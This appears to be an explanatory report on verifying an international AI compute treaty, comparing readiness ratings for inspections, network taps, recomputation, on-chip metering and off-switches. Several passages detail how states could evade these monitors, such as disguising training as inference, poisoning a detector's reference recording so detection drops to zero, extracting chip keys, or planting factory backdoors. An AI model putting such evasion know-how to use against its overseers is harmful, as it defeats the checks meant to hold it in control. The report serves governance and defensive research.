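# Readiness levels and milestone roadmaps for verifying an international AI agreement

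## What a compute treaty would check and what readiness means

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. For artificial intelligence (AI), it would apply to a kind of treaty that does not yet exist, under which states would limit the largest AI training runs or at least declare them to each other. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has studied how one state could check another's compliance, and some have asked how close the necessary equipment is to working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, argues that, as in arms control, a state that holds back alone may give its rival an advantage, so it will want evidence that the rival is holding back too.

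### Why proposals count compute

Most proposals start from computing power, or compute. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers through a huge amount of arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors specialised for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers wire thousands of them into a cluster and house it in a data centre, a building with the power supply and cooling it needs.

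*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an agreement. Four set limits in FLOP, and their thresholds for banning a training run outright range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

Data and algorithms do much to shape what a model can do, but they are hard to regulate because they are very easy to hide. Baker and colleagues compared six resources that go into AI (compute, data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and water) on how narrowly each serves large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. High-end chips score high on both. Algorithms for frontier models are specialised enough but leave almost no physical trace. Electricity needs plenty of visible infrastructure, but it also runs the rest of the economy, so an inspector who followed it would have to look into a great deal of unrelated business.

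The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that frontier developers need compute, that an owner can withhold a chip, unlike a file that has already been copied, and that anyone with access can count chips and measure their speed. Supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips by the board's estimate.

The weakness of this approach is that a FLOP count is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what people worry about. Better algorithms let models do more with the same compute, so a fixed threshold covers less of the danger each year. Baker and colleagues concede that no agreement could use compute thresholds to hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to keep watch on the newest models while defences catch up.

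### The reference agreement

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, describes a pact between the United States and China that is concrete enough to serve as a reference agreement. Each government declares in advance any training run that will use more than a set number of FLOP on the chips the pact covers. The pact forbids a run above that threshold unless the government has declared it and lets the other side monitor it. It sets no ceiling on capability, so both countries may keep building larger models, but each gets warning of the other's large training runs.

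National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A technical secretariat under joint control would receive narrowly specified reports from those records and compare them with inventories of chips. If something looked wrong, the secretariat would request managed access, an inspection under restrictions that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

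Daley assumes, without arguing for it, that both states would accept the bargain. Warning appeals to a state that expects any small lead to be temporary, but much less to a leading state that expects its lead to last.

A laboratory could violate the treaty by declaring a run and then doing twice the declared amount of computing. It could report that a cluster was serving customers while the cluster trained an undeclared model. A government could train a model in a building that the other side does not know about. Or it could split one run over several firms or countries so that each share stays below the threshold. Daley treats this last case as a problem of accounting and attribution, distinct from finding a hidden cluster.

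Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose data centres are examined and who has to show compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks. Under the reference agreement, each government plays both roles, so China proves what happens in Chinese data centres and verifies what happens in American ones. The verifier could also be an international body, which might be easier to trust with secrets but would lack the intelligence services of a major power.

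Any judgement of readiness has to account for the prover being a state. A company's auditor can usually trust at least one other party, such as the chipmaker or the cloud provider. A verifier under the treaty has to allow for a government that has enlisted the chip designer, the factory, the cloud provider and the user in the same deception. Several of the computer security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said this differs from the threats they normally plan for. The state also fears that equipment that can confirm the size of a training run might leak the model or reveal military work on the same machines. No state would install a device that leaked its secrets, even if it caught cheating.

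### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem decades ago, and Baker and colleagues started their framework from the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency checks whether a state's declaration of its nuclear material is correct, meaning that the listed material is what and where the state claims, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out.

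Completeness became a priority gradually. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy. The agency still cannot always confirm both. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the agency could conclude that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use. For another 61 states that had accepted the same extended inspections, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

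In an AI agreement, correctness is the question that equipment in a data centre can help to answer. Suppose a laboratory declares a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hall of 10,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues use a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for that chip, and at half that speed the run would take about 23 days. Sealed power meters on the racks, however, record 46 days of heavy load. Either the chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed or somebody did about twice the declared arithmetic, and the secretariat has reason to ask the laboratory which happened.

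Suppose the declaration is exactly right about the hall it lists, but the same country has a second hall of 10,000 accelerators that it bought before the pact and never declared. The meters in the declared hall would give the same readings whether or not the second hall existed, so making them more precise would not reveal it.

For Baker and colleagues, completeness also covers unreported work on reported machines, and a meter or network tap helps a good deal with detecting that. Neither device can detect an unreported data centre. The main exception among hardware measures is a chip that works only with periodic authorisation, because it would be useless in a hidden data centre too. But inspectors would first have to secure the factories that make such chips and track down the older chips that lack the feature.

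It is uncertain how large a data hall could stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company but located the facilities that hold only 15% of them, though it searched only for large sites. Satellite images work well for finding sites that draw at least about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites don't need the distinctive cooling plant that makes larger ones recognisable. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out that a state could conceal a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger would be hard to hide. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

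How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the treaty's compute threshold. At half of peak speed, 10,000 H100s pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days but need more than three years to reach 10²⁷. A cluster ten times the size would reach 10²⁷ in under four months.

A state that intends to cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so Baker and colleagues treat a regime's overall chance of catching a violation as roughly that of its weakest part. Better meters in declared data halls therefore add little once it is easier to cheat in a hidden one.

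### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose a scheme with six layers. They define a layer as a family of similar mechanisms that could in principle check all declared and undeclared computing on its own, so using several layers provides redundancy.

1. Security features inside the AI chips ensure that each chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of what it computed, a kind of statement known as attestation.
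2. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, let the verifier compare the data that chips exchanged with what the declared work should have produced.
3. Analog sensors measure power draw and other physical quantities, and the verifier checks whether the declared work, a sample of which it reruns on chips it trusts, accounts for all the computing that took place.
4. Whistleblower programmes give employees a protected, and perhaps paid, way to report a violation.
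5. Interviews with staff may expose a false account through its inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations through informants, intercepted communications and cyber operations, with or without the other state's help.

The two layers that attach devices to the chips deal with hidden data centres by tracking samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, or by locking whole servers. The layers that depend on people need little new technology and draw on large workforces. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini names 1,254. It is hard to say how well these layers would work, because a state could confine a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the equipment until research makes substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of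 AI Compute* (2026) similarly reports that the mechanisms treaty verification needs most are still in research and development.

### The readiness scale

A technology described as "in research and development" could be anything from a sketch to a nearly finished product. Engineers make finer distinctions with the technology readiness level (TRL), a scale that Stan Sadin, a researcher at the US space agency NASA, conceived in 1974. Its original seven levels had no formal definitions until 1989, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. NASA moved to nine levels in the 1990s, and other government bodies and industries adopted the scale, often adjusting the wording.

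The definitions below follow a common European version given in DiSSCo's *Technical Readiness Levels*. The right-hand column gives examples of the evidence a network tap for checking declared training runs would need at each level.

| Level | Definition | Evidence for a network tap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Studies show that training leaves a regular pattern in the traffic between chips |
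| 2 | Technology concept formulated | A written design explains how a tap would use that pattern |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | On a bench, recorded traffic is enough to tell two workloads apart |
| 4 | Technology validated in lab | Tap and analysis software work together on a small laboratory cluster |
| 5 | Technology validated in relevant environment | The same parts cope with data-centre cables and speeds |
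| 6 | Technology demonstrated in relevant environment | A working model checks a full training run under those conditions |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in operational environment | A prototype runs in a commercial data centre |
| 8 | System complete and qualified | The final design passes its acceptance tests |
| 9 | Actual system proven in operational environment | Taps do their job under an agreement in force |

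A technology moves up a level when it is demonstrated in a harder setting. A paper study is enough for level 1. Around level 4, the parts have to work together in a laboratory. From level 5, the setting has to reproduce the conditions of real use, and from level 7, it has to be the place where the technology will be used.

A rating applies to a particular design. In NASA's example, the space shuttle's fuel cell was at level 9, but a major improvement to it would start again at level 1 while the old design kept its rating. Similarly, a tap that works on one generation of accelerators could drop to a lower level when the next generation arrives with different connections. Moving up the scale also tends to be slow. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make some jet engines quieter, took about seven years to go from concept to commercial aircraft, and a NASA manager thought that was unusually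 fast.

The levels are less exact than they look. iNEMI's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, which adapts NASA's definitions for electronics, describes them as an expert but subjective view. None of the nine definitions mentions an opponent trying to defeat the device, a serious omission for a treaty between rivals.

### From a rating to a roadmap

KTN's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)* calls a level a "snapshot". A rating records how ready a design is on the day of the assessment, but not what to do next. A roadmap adds this by listing milestones in order, each a capability that somebody must demonstrate in a stated test before the next step makes sense.

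A rating gives a technology's current readiness, such as "network taps are at level 4." A milestone is a specific result to reach, such as a tap on a working cluster of a thousand accelerators detecting an undeclared training run while a red team, a group appointed to attack the system, tries to disguise the traffic. A roadmap would schedule that test before anyone orders taps by the hundred thousand.

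The order of work has to be based on something other than the readiness ratings. Baker and colleagues would have developers build and pilot a mechanism first, then have world-class red teams attack it, and only then manufacture it, because the best attackers and the chip industry have little time to spare and should not spend it on designs that a modest pilot would have ruled out. Sometimes one piece of equipment depends on another. For example, rerunning a sample of a laboratory's work requires a cluster that the verifier trusts to give correct results and the laboratory trusts to protect its secrets. Until somebody builds one, a trial of the rerunning software can show that the method works when the parties trust each other, but a trial between rivals has to wait.

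## How published assessments from 2024 to 2026 rate the mechanisms

Between November 2024 and April 2026, researchers published several assessments of the mechanisms that a treaty like the reference agreement would rely on. Samar Ansari of the University of Chester tied the grades in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* to technology readiness levels. The other researchers used their own scales or none. Some of their disagreements are about the technology, but many arise because two groups used the same word for different things or graded different versions of the same device.

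### Four ways of grading

Ansari reviewed the policy and engineering literature from 2022 to 2026 and merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor what chips do, six verify claims about that work, and seven enforce limits on it. Each mechanism goes into one of four tiers:

- Currently deployable (TRL 7 to 9): functional prototypes or production systems exist.
- Near-term (TRL 4 to 6): engineers still have work to do, but the mechanism needs no fundamental research.
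- Requires R&D (TRL 2 to 3): the mechanism is technically plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- Speculative (TRL 1): there is a concept but no clear way to build it.

Ansari's tiers match the readiness levels only loosely. A functional prototype is enough for Ansari's top tier, but it reaches level 7 on the European scale only when it works where it will be used. The difference matters for workload classification, software that distinguishes AI training from other computing by signs such as power draw and network traffic. Ansari puts it in the top tier for use with cooperative cloud providers because classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises the work, and Ansari lowers the grade to near-term for that use.

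Ansari graded the most advanced version of each mechanism in the public record and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The grades are one person's reading of the literature, made without polling experts or seeking an independent review. Ansari acknowledges that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) asked what governments would need in order to stop dangerous AI development altogether, and which tools each of five published or proposed plans would depend on. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. They listed 35 interventions, from watching for new chip factories to tracking individual researchers. They graded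 fifteen High, meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way, and twelve Medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. They graded the other eight Low, meaning that the intervention lacks even a functional prototype and that important aspects of it remain undefined. They call all of these grades preliminary best estimates.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had used the same grades of high, medium and low eight months earlier, but defined them differently. They estimated whether a mechanism would be feasible if governments pushed as hard as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. High means that the world basically knows how to do it. Medium means that it still needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably produce in a year. Low covers very difficult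 technical projects and politically intractable ones.

Scher and Thiergart can grade a mechanism High even if nobody has built it. They gave many items that grade, but they write that the vast majority of the approaches they cover need years of research before anyone could use them. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the grades.

Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe the main strengths and weaknesses of each of their six layers, but did not grade them. They also listed the problems that researchers still have to solve before the technical layers would work. These descriptions are harder to put in a table than grades, but they give more detail about what is missing.

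### The ratings side by side

The table lists eight mechanisms, with the assessments in order of publication. "No entry" means that the group did not list the mechanism separately.

| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Possible immediately, given access | High | Not a layer of its own | Currently deployable |
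| Chip registries | High | High for tracking shipments | Not a layer of its own | Near-term |
| Network taps | High for traffic sensors | No entry | Would work with existing chips, but analysis of the traffic is unsolved | No entry |
| Recomputation | Medium | No entry | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs trusted clusters | Included in proof of training |
| Location checks | High for timing signals, Medium for GPS or phone masts | Low | Not a layer of its own | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
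| On-chip metering | Medium for licences that cap FLOP | Low | Severe, unsolved security problems | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Medium | No entry | Treated together with recomputation | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches | Medium for licences in firmware | High in the data centre, Low in the chip | Same security problems as metering, plus a risk of abuse | Requires R&D |

### Inspections, registries and human sources

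The methods that need the least new equipment get the highest grades. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors could start at once if states let them into the data centres. According to MIRI's *Summary* of that work, inspectors could count chips, look for signs of tampering, audit security and set up cameras almost immediately with current technology.

Ansari gives inspections the top grade, which looks a little generous under Ansari's own rule of taking the more cautious view where sources disagree. The grade rests partly on Barnett and colleagues, who see no technological hurdle. But Ansari also reports that Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expected inspections to need some further research, though no fundamental breakthrough. That is close to the definition of near-term.

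The top grade also applies only to an ordinary visit. Ansari cites a separate study of AI auditing by Miles Brundage and colleagues, whose most demanding level of assurance includes inspections at short notice, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues consider that level not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Counting the chips also doesn't show what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart give only a Medium rating to having inspectors review a developer's code to confirm that no large training run is under way. They think this would be fairly easy technically but would require a great deal of access and might expose secrets.

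Scher and Thiergart rate chip registries High while Ansari rates them near-term, mostly because they included different things. Scher and Thiergart graded a rule that owners must report which chips they hold and where. Ansari's entry also includes ways to tell one chip from another, such as physical unclonable functions, tiny manufacturing differences that could serve as a chip's fingerprint and that still need research. Scher and Thiergart grade chip identity separately, also as High, but caution that a plain serial number would not withstand an adversary. Ansari considers one part of the tracking work deployable now, which is analyzing customs data to find shipments that evade export controls.

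Human sources also rate well on these scales. Barnett and colleagues rate both whistleblowers and espionage High. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but in the same table they describe the effectiveness of all three layers that depend on people as unclear. Interviews, for example, depend on whether accomplices can lie without being caught. A scale based on whether any technology is missing will put a whistleblower hotline at the top, whether or not anyone would call it. The same applies to inspections, to a lesser degree.

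### Why one group rates location checks Low and another High

The ratings in the table differ most on remote checks of a chip's location. In the highest-rated version, several servers send the chip a challenge that only it can answer and time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be.

Scher and Thiergart rate location tracking High, Ansari calls the software version near-term, and Barnett and colleagues rate the hardware-enabled version Low. All three assessments cite the same 2024 study, in which Brass and Aarne judged software-only timing checks feasible and relatively cheap, so new evidence doesn't explain the spread. Rival schools of thought don't explain it either, because Aaron Scher co-wrote both the High and the Low assessments.

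The groups graded different things, but Barnett and colleagues and Ansari agree about location checks that run on secure hardware. Barnett and colleagues define their entry as checks that use secure hardware features, such as the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), a proposed secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and check what the chip does. Nobody had a working FlexHEG in July 2025. Ansari's second location entry, for hardware with strong tamper resistance, is in the "requires R&D" tier, whose definition also says that no working prototype exists.

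Scher and Thiergart graded the timing method and described its main weakness in a note. The chip proves its identity with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and they say it is unclear whether current chips could protect that key from an owner who attacks them physically. An owner who extracted the key could answer the servers from anywhere. Their list covers key protection under other entries, such as tamper-proof chips, and they rate those entries Medium.

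The better grades therefore apply when the chip's owner is unlikely to open it, and the Low grade applies when the owner might. Under the reference agreement, the owner may be acting for a government with a first-rate laboratory, so a treaty negotiator should go by the Low grade. MIRI's summary similarly concludes that remote location checks need better tamper-proofing first.

### The missing entry for network taps

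Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a multilateral treaty most needs are the least mature. Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification. Four of them (on-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG-based records and off-switches) are in the "requires R&D" tier. The other two are physical inspections, which Ansari considers deployable, and controls on the chip supply chain, which are partly deployable. Ansari also gives high scores for treaty use to power monitoring and chip registries, which are at least near-term.

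Based on these ratings, states could soon have tools that show where chips are, how many there are and roughly how much power they use. Tools that show what the chips compute, or that stop the computation, are immature.

Ansari's list of 20 mechanisms also has no network taps, although the idea was not obscure by April 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) names three earlier works on checking a cluster at the network level. Baker and colleagues describe a full layer of taps. Harack and colleagues (2025) propose "digital perimeters" that commit the operator to a record of the cluster's traffic. Scher and Thiergart examine networking equipment that would limit bandwidth so much that groups of chips could serve users but not train a large model together. Ansari includes something like this last idea, external limits on cluster size, and calls it near-term.

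It isn't clear how taps would have been rated. Scher and Thiergart give High to sensors that gather data on power draw or network traffic. Baker and colleagues leave open whether suitable taps are already on the market or engineers need to design new ones. They consider two other parts unsolved: the analysis, which must show from the captured traffic that a cluster ran the declared work and nothing else, and a small cluster that both sides trust enough to do the analysis on. By Ansari's definitions, the tap itself would probably be near-term and the complete check would require R&D.

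Adding taps would therefore not change Ansari's broad conclusion, but it would weaken the argument that follows from it. Ansari warns that the opportunity to build verification into AI hardware is closing, because it depends on a few manufacturers making nearly all the advanced chips. That matters a great deal for functions that have to be designed into new chips, but much less for devices that can be attached to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues expect that taps could be attached this way, although they add that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

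Barnett and colleagues have no entry for taps either. Their nearest entry, which they grade High, broadly covers monitoring or restricting chips at the data-centre level. Their examples are kill-switches, limits on the connections between chips, and workload classification from outside measurements. One grade does not seem to fit all three. Scher and Thiergart had given limits enforced through networking equipment a High, but they thought that classifying work by outside measurements such as power use would be difficult against a state trying to fool the verifier.

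### Recomputation and proof of training

Recomputation has fewer ratings than its importance would suggest. Scher and Thiergart grade it Medium. They say it depends on a data centre that both sides trust, which they also grade Medium, and note that securing one may be difficult and may even require new AI chips. Barnett and colleagues don't list recomputation, and Ansari includes it in proof of training.

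In proof of training, a developer saves snapshots of the model during a run, along with a record of the data and settings, and a verifier checks, for example by recomputation, that this record accounts for the finished model. Ansari puts proof of training in the "requires R&D" tier because existing schemes rely on plausible tests without a proof of security, and none works at the scale of a frontier run without prohibitive cost.

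Scher and Thiergart rate the verification of training records Medium, but their own note makes that look optimistic. They say it may be impossible to know that a given record is the only one that could have led to the saved snapshots. If so, a developer might invent an innocent record to explain a model that came from a forbidden run, and 200 experts working for a year might not solve the problem. Baker and colleagues list the same threat as an open problem and want tests that would detect code and data written to fool a partial rerun.

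### Metering and off-switches inside the chip

Assessors agree most about functions inside the chip. Ansari rates on-chip metering at TRL 2 to 3, and Barnett and colleagues rate hardware-enabled monitoring Low. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state, though they say the existing features might turn out to be secure enough.

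A good deal of hardware already works despite these low grades. According to Ansari, the RAND report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024) points out that the H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and power. Extra logic could compare the count with a maximum set by a licence. As an engineering tool, the counter is a finished product and would sit at or near level 9. Ansari considers it the weakest basis for a treaty meter, because engineers made it for debugging and left it accessible through the chip's firmware. Kulp and colleagues called for more research on keeping such functions secure in an adversary's hands.

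Scher and Thiergart's Medium rating applies to a similar shortcut, an operating licence that a firmware update would add to current chips and that could expire after a fixed number of FLOP. They expect the licence to fail against a state on its own and suggest adding security cameras to show whether anyone has tampered with the chips, so the rating is for the licence and cameras together.

The off-switch row shows both the best and the worst grade from Barnett and colleagues because they rate two kinds of off-switch separately. They include chip kill-switches in data-centre controls, which they rate High, and limits enforced by hardware inside or attached to the chip in hardware-enabled mechanisms, which they rate Low. The RAND report described an example of the second kind, in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, and compared it to Intel On Demand, a commercial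 product that unlocks processor features for customers who have paid for them. Despite this commercial precedent for licensing, Ansari puts hardware off-switches in the "requires R&D" tier.

Ansari rates remote disablement as requiring R&D technically and as speculative politically, since few states would accept a rival being able to turn off their data centres. Baker and colleagues share this worry and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. No other mechanism in Ansari's summary has a separate political rating, although states might object just as strongly to inspectors or taps.

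### Shared authors and shared sources

The agreement among the four assessments is less persuasive because some of them draw on others. Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues for both the high readiness of data-centre inspections and the low readiness of on-chip mechanisms, so the agreement on those two rows is not independent confirmation. Ansari also cites the 2024 study by Wasil and colleagues on inspections, which Peter Barnett co-wrote.

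The assessments overlap in other ways too. Scher worked on both of the MIRI assessments. Gabriel Kulp led the RAND report that Ansari relies on for chip security, and is also one of Baker's co-authors. Scher and Thiergart list then-unpublished work by Baker and colleagues as a source on recomputation and sensors, and thank Baker and Kulp for discussion or feedback. None of this is improper in a field with so few specialists, but it means the assessments come from roughly two groups of authors and one reviewer who read both groups' work.

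Whether the assessors worked independently matters most for the positive grades. It is a matter of public record that nobody has built a tamper-resistant meter for AI chips, so that claim would hold even if the assessors had copied it from each other. But when two groups say that inspections face no technological hurdle, their agreement is stronger evidence if each examined what an inspector would have to do. None of the four assessments tested any equipment, and Barnett and colleagues give no reasons for individual grades.

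### Amodo's grades for the parts of a recomputation system

The *Verification SitRep* (situation report) from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, gives a finer set of grades. It tracks the technology needed to check declared work by recomputation, breaking a system into components and grading each as on track, not on track or not started. The grades here are as reported in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing.

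Lucid's account is that the algorithms have made significant progress, while almost everything needed to turn them into an installed system has not. Four components are not on track:

- security for the servers that rerun the work;
- verification reporting;
- assurance that taps have gone in properly;
- physical security and audits.

The red-teaming of recomputation has not started.

Rating recomputation's components separately is more useful to a planner than Scher and Thiergart's single rating of Medium. Recomputation could look fairly advanced to someone who reads the papers on its algorithms and quite immature to someone who has to install it, and both would be right. The lagging components are also the ones a rival would attack. An operator who can route a cable around the network tap does not need to defeat the mathematics, and a prover who doubts that the servers rerunning its work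 are secure will not hand over its training data.

Readers can't convert these grades into readiness levels, because "on track" depends on a schedule and Lucid doesn't state which one Amodo used. A component could work and still be behind schedule. Both firms also have an interest in showing that the field has gaps and that their own work will fill them. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, so it is grading a field in which it competes for support. Lucid cites the poor grades as a reason for its own 18-month project, which aims to take components from "not started" or "not on track" to "red teamed".

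Other evidence also supports the unfavourable grades. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents what its author calls a first, high-level reference architecture for a complete system. The author asks readers to look for flaws in the design on paper before anyone takes it into a laboratory. The design is therefore at about level 2 on the European scale, a written concept, although some of the parts it would need are already for sale.

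## Why technology readiness levels fit verification between rivals poorly

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* grades workload classification twice, once for cooperative cloud providers and once for operators who disguise what they run. The nine readiness levels don't make this distinction. NASA devised the scale for space hardware, which has to survive radiation, cold and vibration, and those conditions don't change in response to how a part works. Under the reference agreement, however, a monitoring device has to keep working when a government can study it and look for a way around it.

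AcqNotes' *Technology Readiness Level*, a guide to US defence purchasing, puts a technology at level 8 once it works in its final form "under expected conditions". A state that wants to hide a training run will look for conditions that the testers did not expect. If it invents an attack that exploits them, the device becomes less ready even though nobody has altered it, whereas in ordinary engineering a design loses readiness when its makers change it.

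### What 95% accuracy would mean for an inspector

The classifiers that received Ansari's top grade identified AI training with 95% accuracy among cooperative users. An accuracy figure combines false alarms and misses, so it doesn't show what share of honest workloads a classifier would flag. If the share were 5% and the treaty's secretariat ran the classifier on 1,000 honest workloads, inspectors would have about 50 false alarms to investigate.

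If there is also one hidden training run and the classifier catches it, one alarm in 51 is real. If the cheat has disguised the run well enough, the inspectors still receive 50 alarms, all of them false, and the list looks much the same. The outcome depends on how often the classifier misses runs that someone is trying to hide, and nobody had systematically measured that rate when Ansari wrote in April 2026.

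In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Across all workloads, it was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the jobs that were not training, which would cut the 50 false alarms to about 31. They then attacked their own classifier over five rounds, devising 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference (running a finished model) or imitating cryptocurrency mining. For each family, they trained the classifier on all the others and tested it on that one.

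Detection stayed at 90% or better for 15 of the 20 families but fell to 43% in the worst case, where the evader had studied earlier versions of the classifier. The same software on the same chips therefore scores 98% or 43%, depending on who is using the chips. Both figures assume that the chips' owner cannot switch off or forge the readings. When the owner is the suspect, preventing this takes protective hardware, which is immature according to the assessments in the previous section.

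A sensor outside the chip avoids that assumption. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cable to separate training from other work, with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. A detector hardened against disguises then caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of four new methods. The fourth method, a light form of fine-tuning diluted with other work, reduced detection to between 48% and 88%. Adding a second test, which looks for the moment when training updates the model, raised detection to at least 98%. The probe's readiness therefore fell and rose again within a single study, although only the attack and the analysis had changed.

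### The device, the installation and the builder

The most recent of these tests, in November 2026, shows how a good sensor can fail because of how people set it up. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the current that a chip draws during permitted work and later flags anything that looks different. On one Nvidia H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous day-long recording, it caught all 188 episodes of training that the operator had slipped between periods of declared work, typically three seconds after the training began.

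The reference recording has to come from the operator's own chip, so the operator can tamper with it. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, about 90 seconds, to the 340 windows of permitted work, about 28 minutes, that set the alarm threshold. The detection rate for one of the disguised runs fell to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on honest work, so it would have looked healthy to an inspector. Running some known training as a check would not have exposed the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of undisguised training.

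A readiness level for the probe would not reflect this weakness, which is in the procedure for making the recording. The test also did not include an operator who studies the detector and then adjusts the disguise, which is how Rahman and Tajdari got their worst result.

Defence engineers had noticed a milder version of the problem. The National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024) summarises a workshop for the US Army at which NASA's Steven Hirshorn called readiness levels one-dimensional because they measure how mature a technology is but not how hard it will be to mature it further. Other speakers stressed that parts which work separately may not work together. This could happen with recomputation, which needs network taps, software and a secure cluster that all work together.

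Between rivals, it also matters who made the equipment, because the same device may be at level 9 for one government and unusable for the other. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of functions built into chips, and they want both parties to vet any network tap. A tap from an American factory that has worked for years in American data centres would be at level 9, yet the Chinese government could refuse to install it for fear that it sends copied traffic to Washington. If China made the tap, American inspectors would worry that it leaves out some of the traffic.

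### Three kinds of opponent

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts potential attackers of governance hardware into three tiers. The table lists the attacks each tier could carry out and how those attacks would affect a readiness rating.

| Opponent | Attacks within reach | Effect on a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Changing firmware, reshaping workloads to fool a classifier, exploiting errors in licence checks | Ratings for signed firmware and secure start-up mostly hold, because chips such as the H100 already have some form of both; ratings for classifiers drop |
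| Well-funded non-state group in a permissive country | Working out secret keys from a chip's power use, disturbing its voltage to corrupt a licence check | Designs that rely on very small security circuits drop, because defences against these attacks take up chip area |
| State with a semiconductor laboratory | Rewiring or probing individual chips, planting a backdoor during design or manufacture | Attestation drops from near-term to "requires R&D"; a backdoor can invalidate the rating of a whole production run |

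Even the weakest opponent can lower the classifier's rating, because reshaping a workload doesn't require a laboratory. Attestation holds up against stronger opponents. Cloud companies already sell a version of it to protect customers from one another, and its rating falls most when the chip's owner can attack it physically.

Ansari doubts that a treaty needs hardware that no state can open, because rewiring chips with an ion beam is slow, has to be done one chip at a time, and a forbidden training run takes thousands of chips. Ansari therefore suggests tamper evidence as the standard. Cheating should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying would, and a state that attacks its own chips should leave traces that inspectors can find later. Ansari compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors do not make it physically impossible to divert nuclear material.

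If a state has altered 1,000 of the 10,000 chips in a declared hall, an inspector who picks 30 at random and can recognise an altered chip has a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the state has altered only 100, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would need to examine about 300 chips for a 95% chance. Small violations are harder to find this way, but they also matter less, because 100 chips would add very little to a large run.

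The calculation does not help against a backdoor that a factory has put into every chip, because all the samples would look alike. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from a state. To find such a backdoor, an inspector would have to compare a scan of the chip with its design files, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

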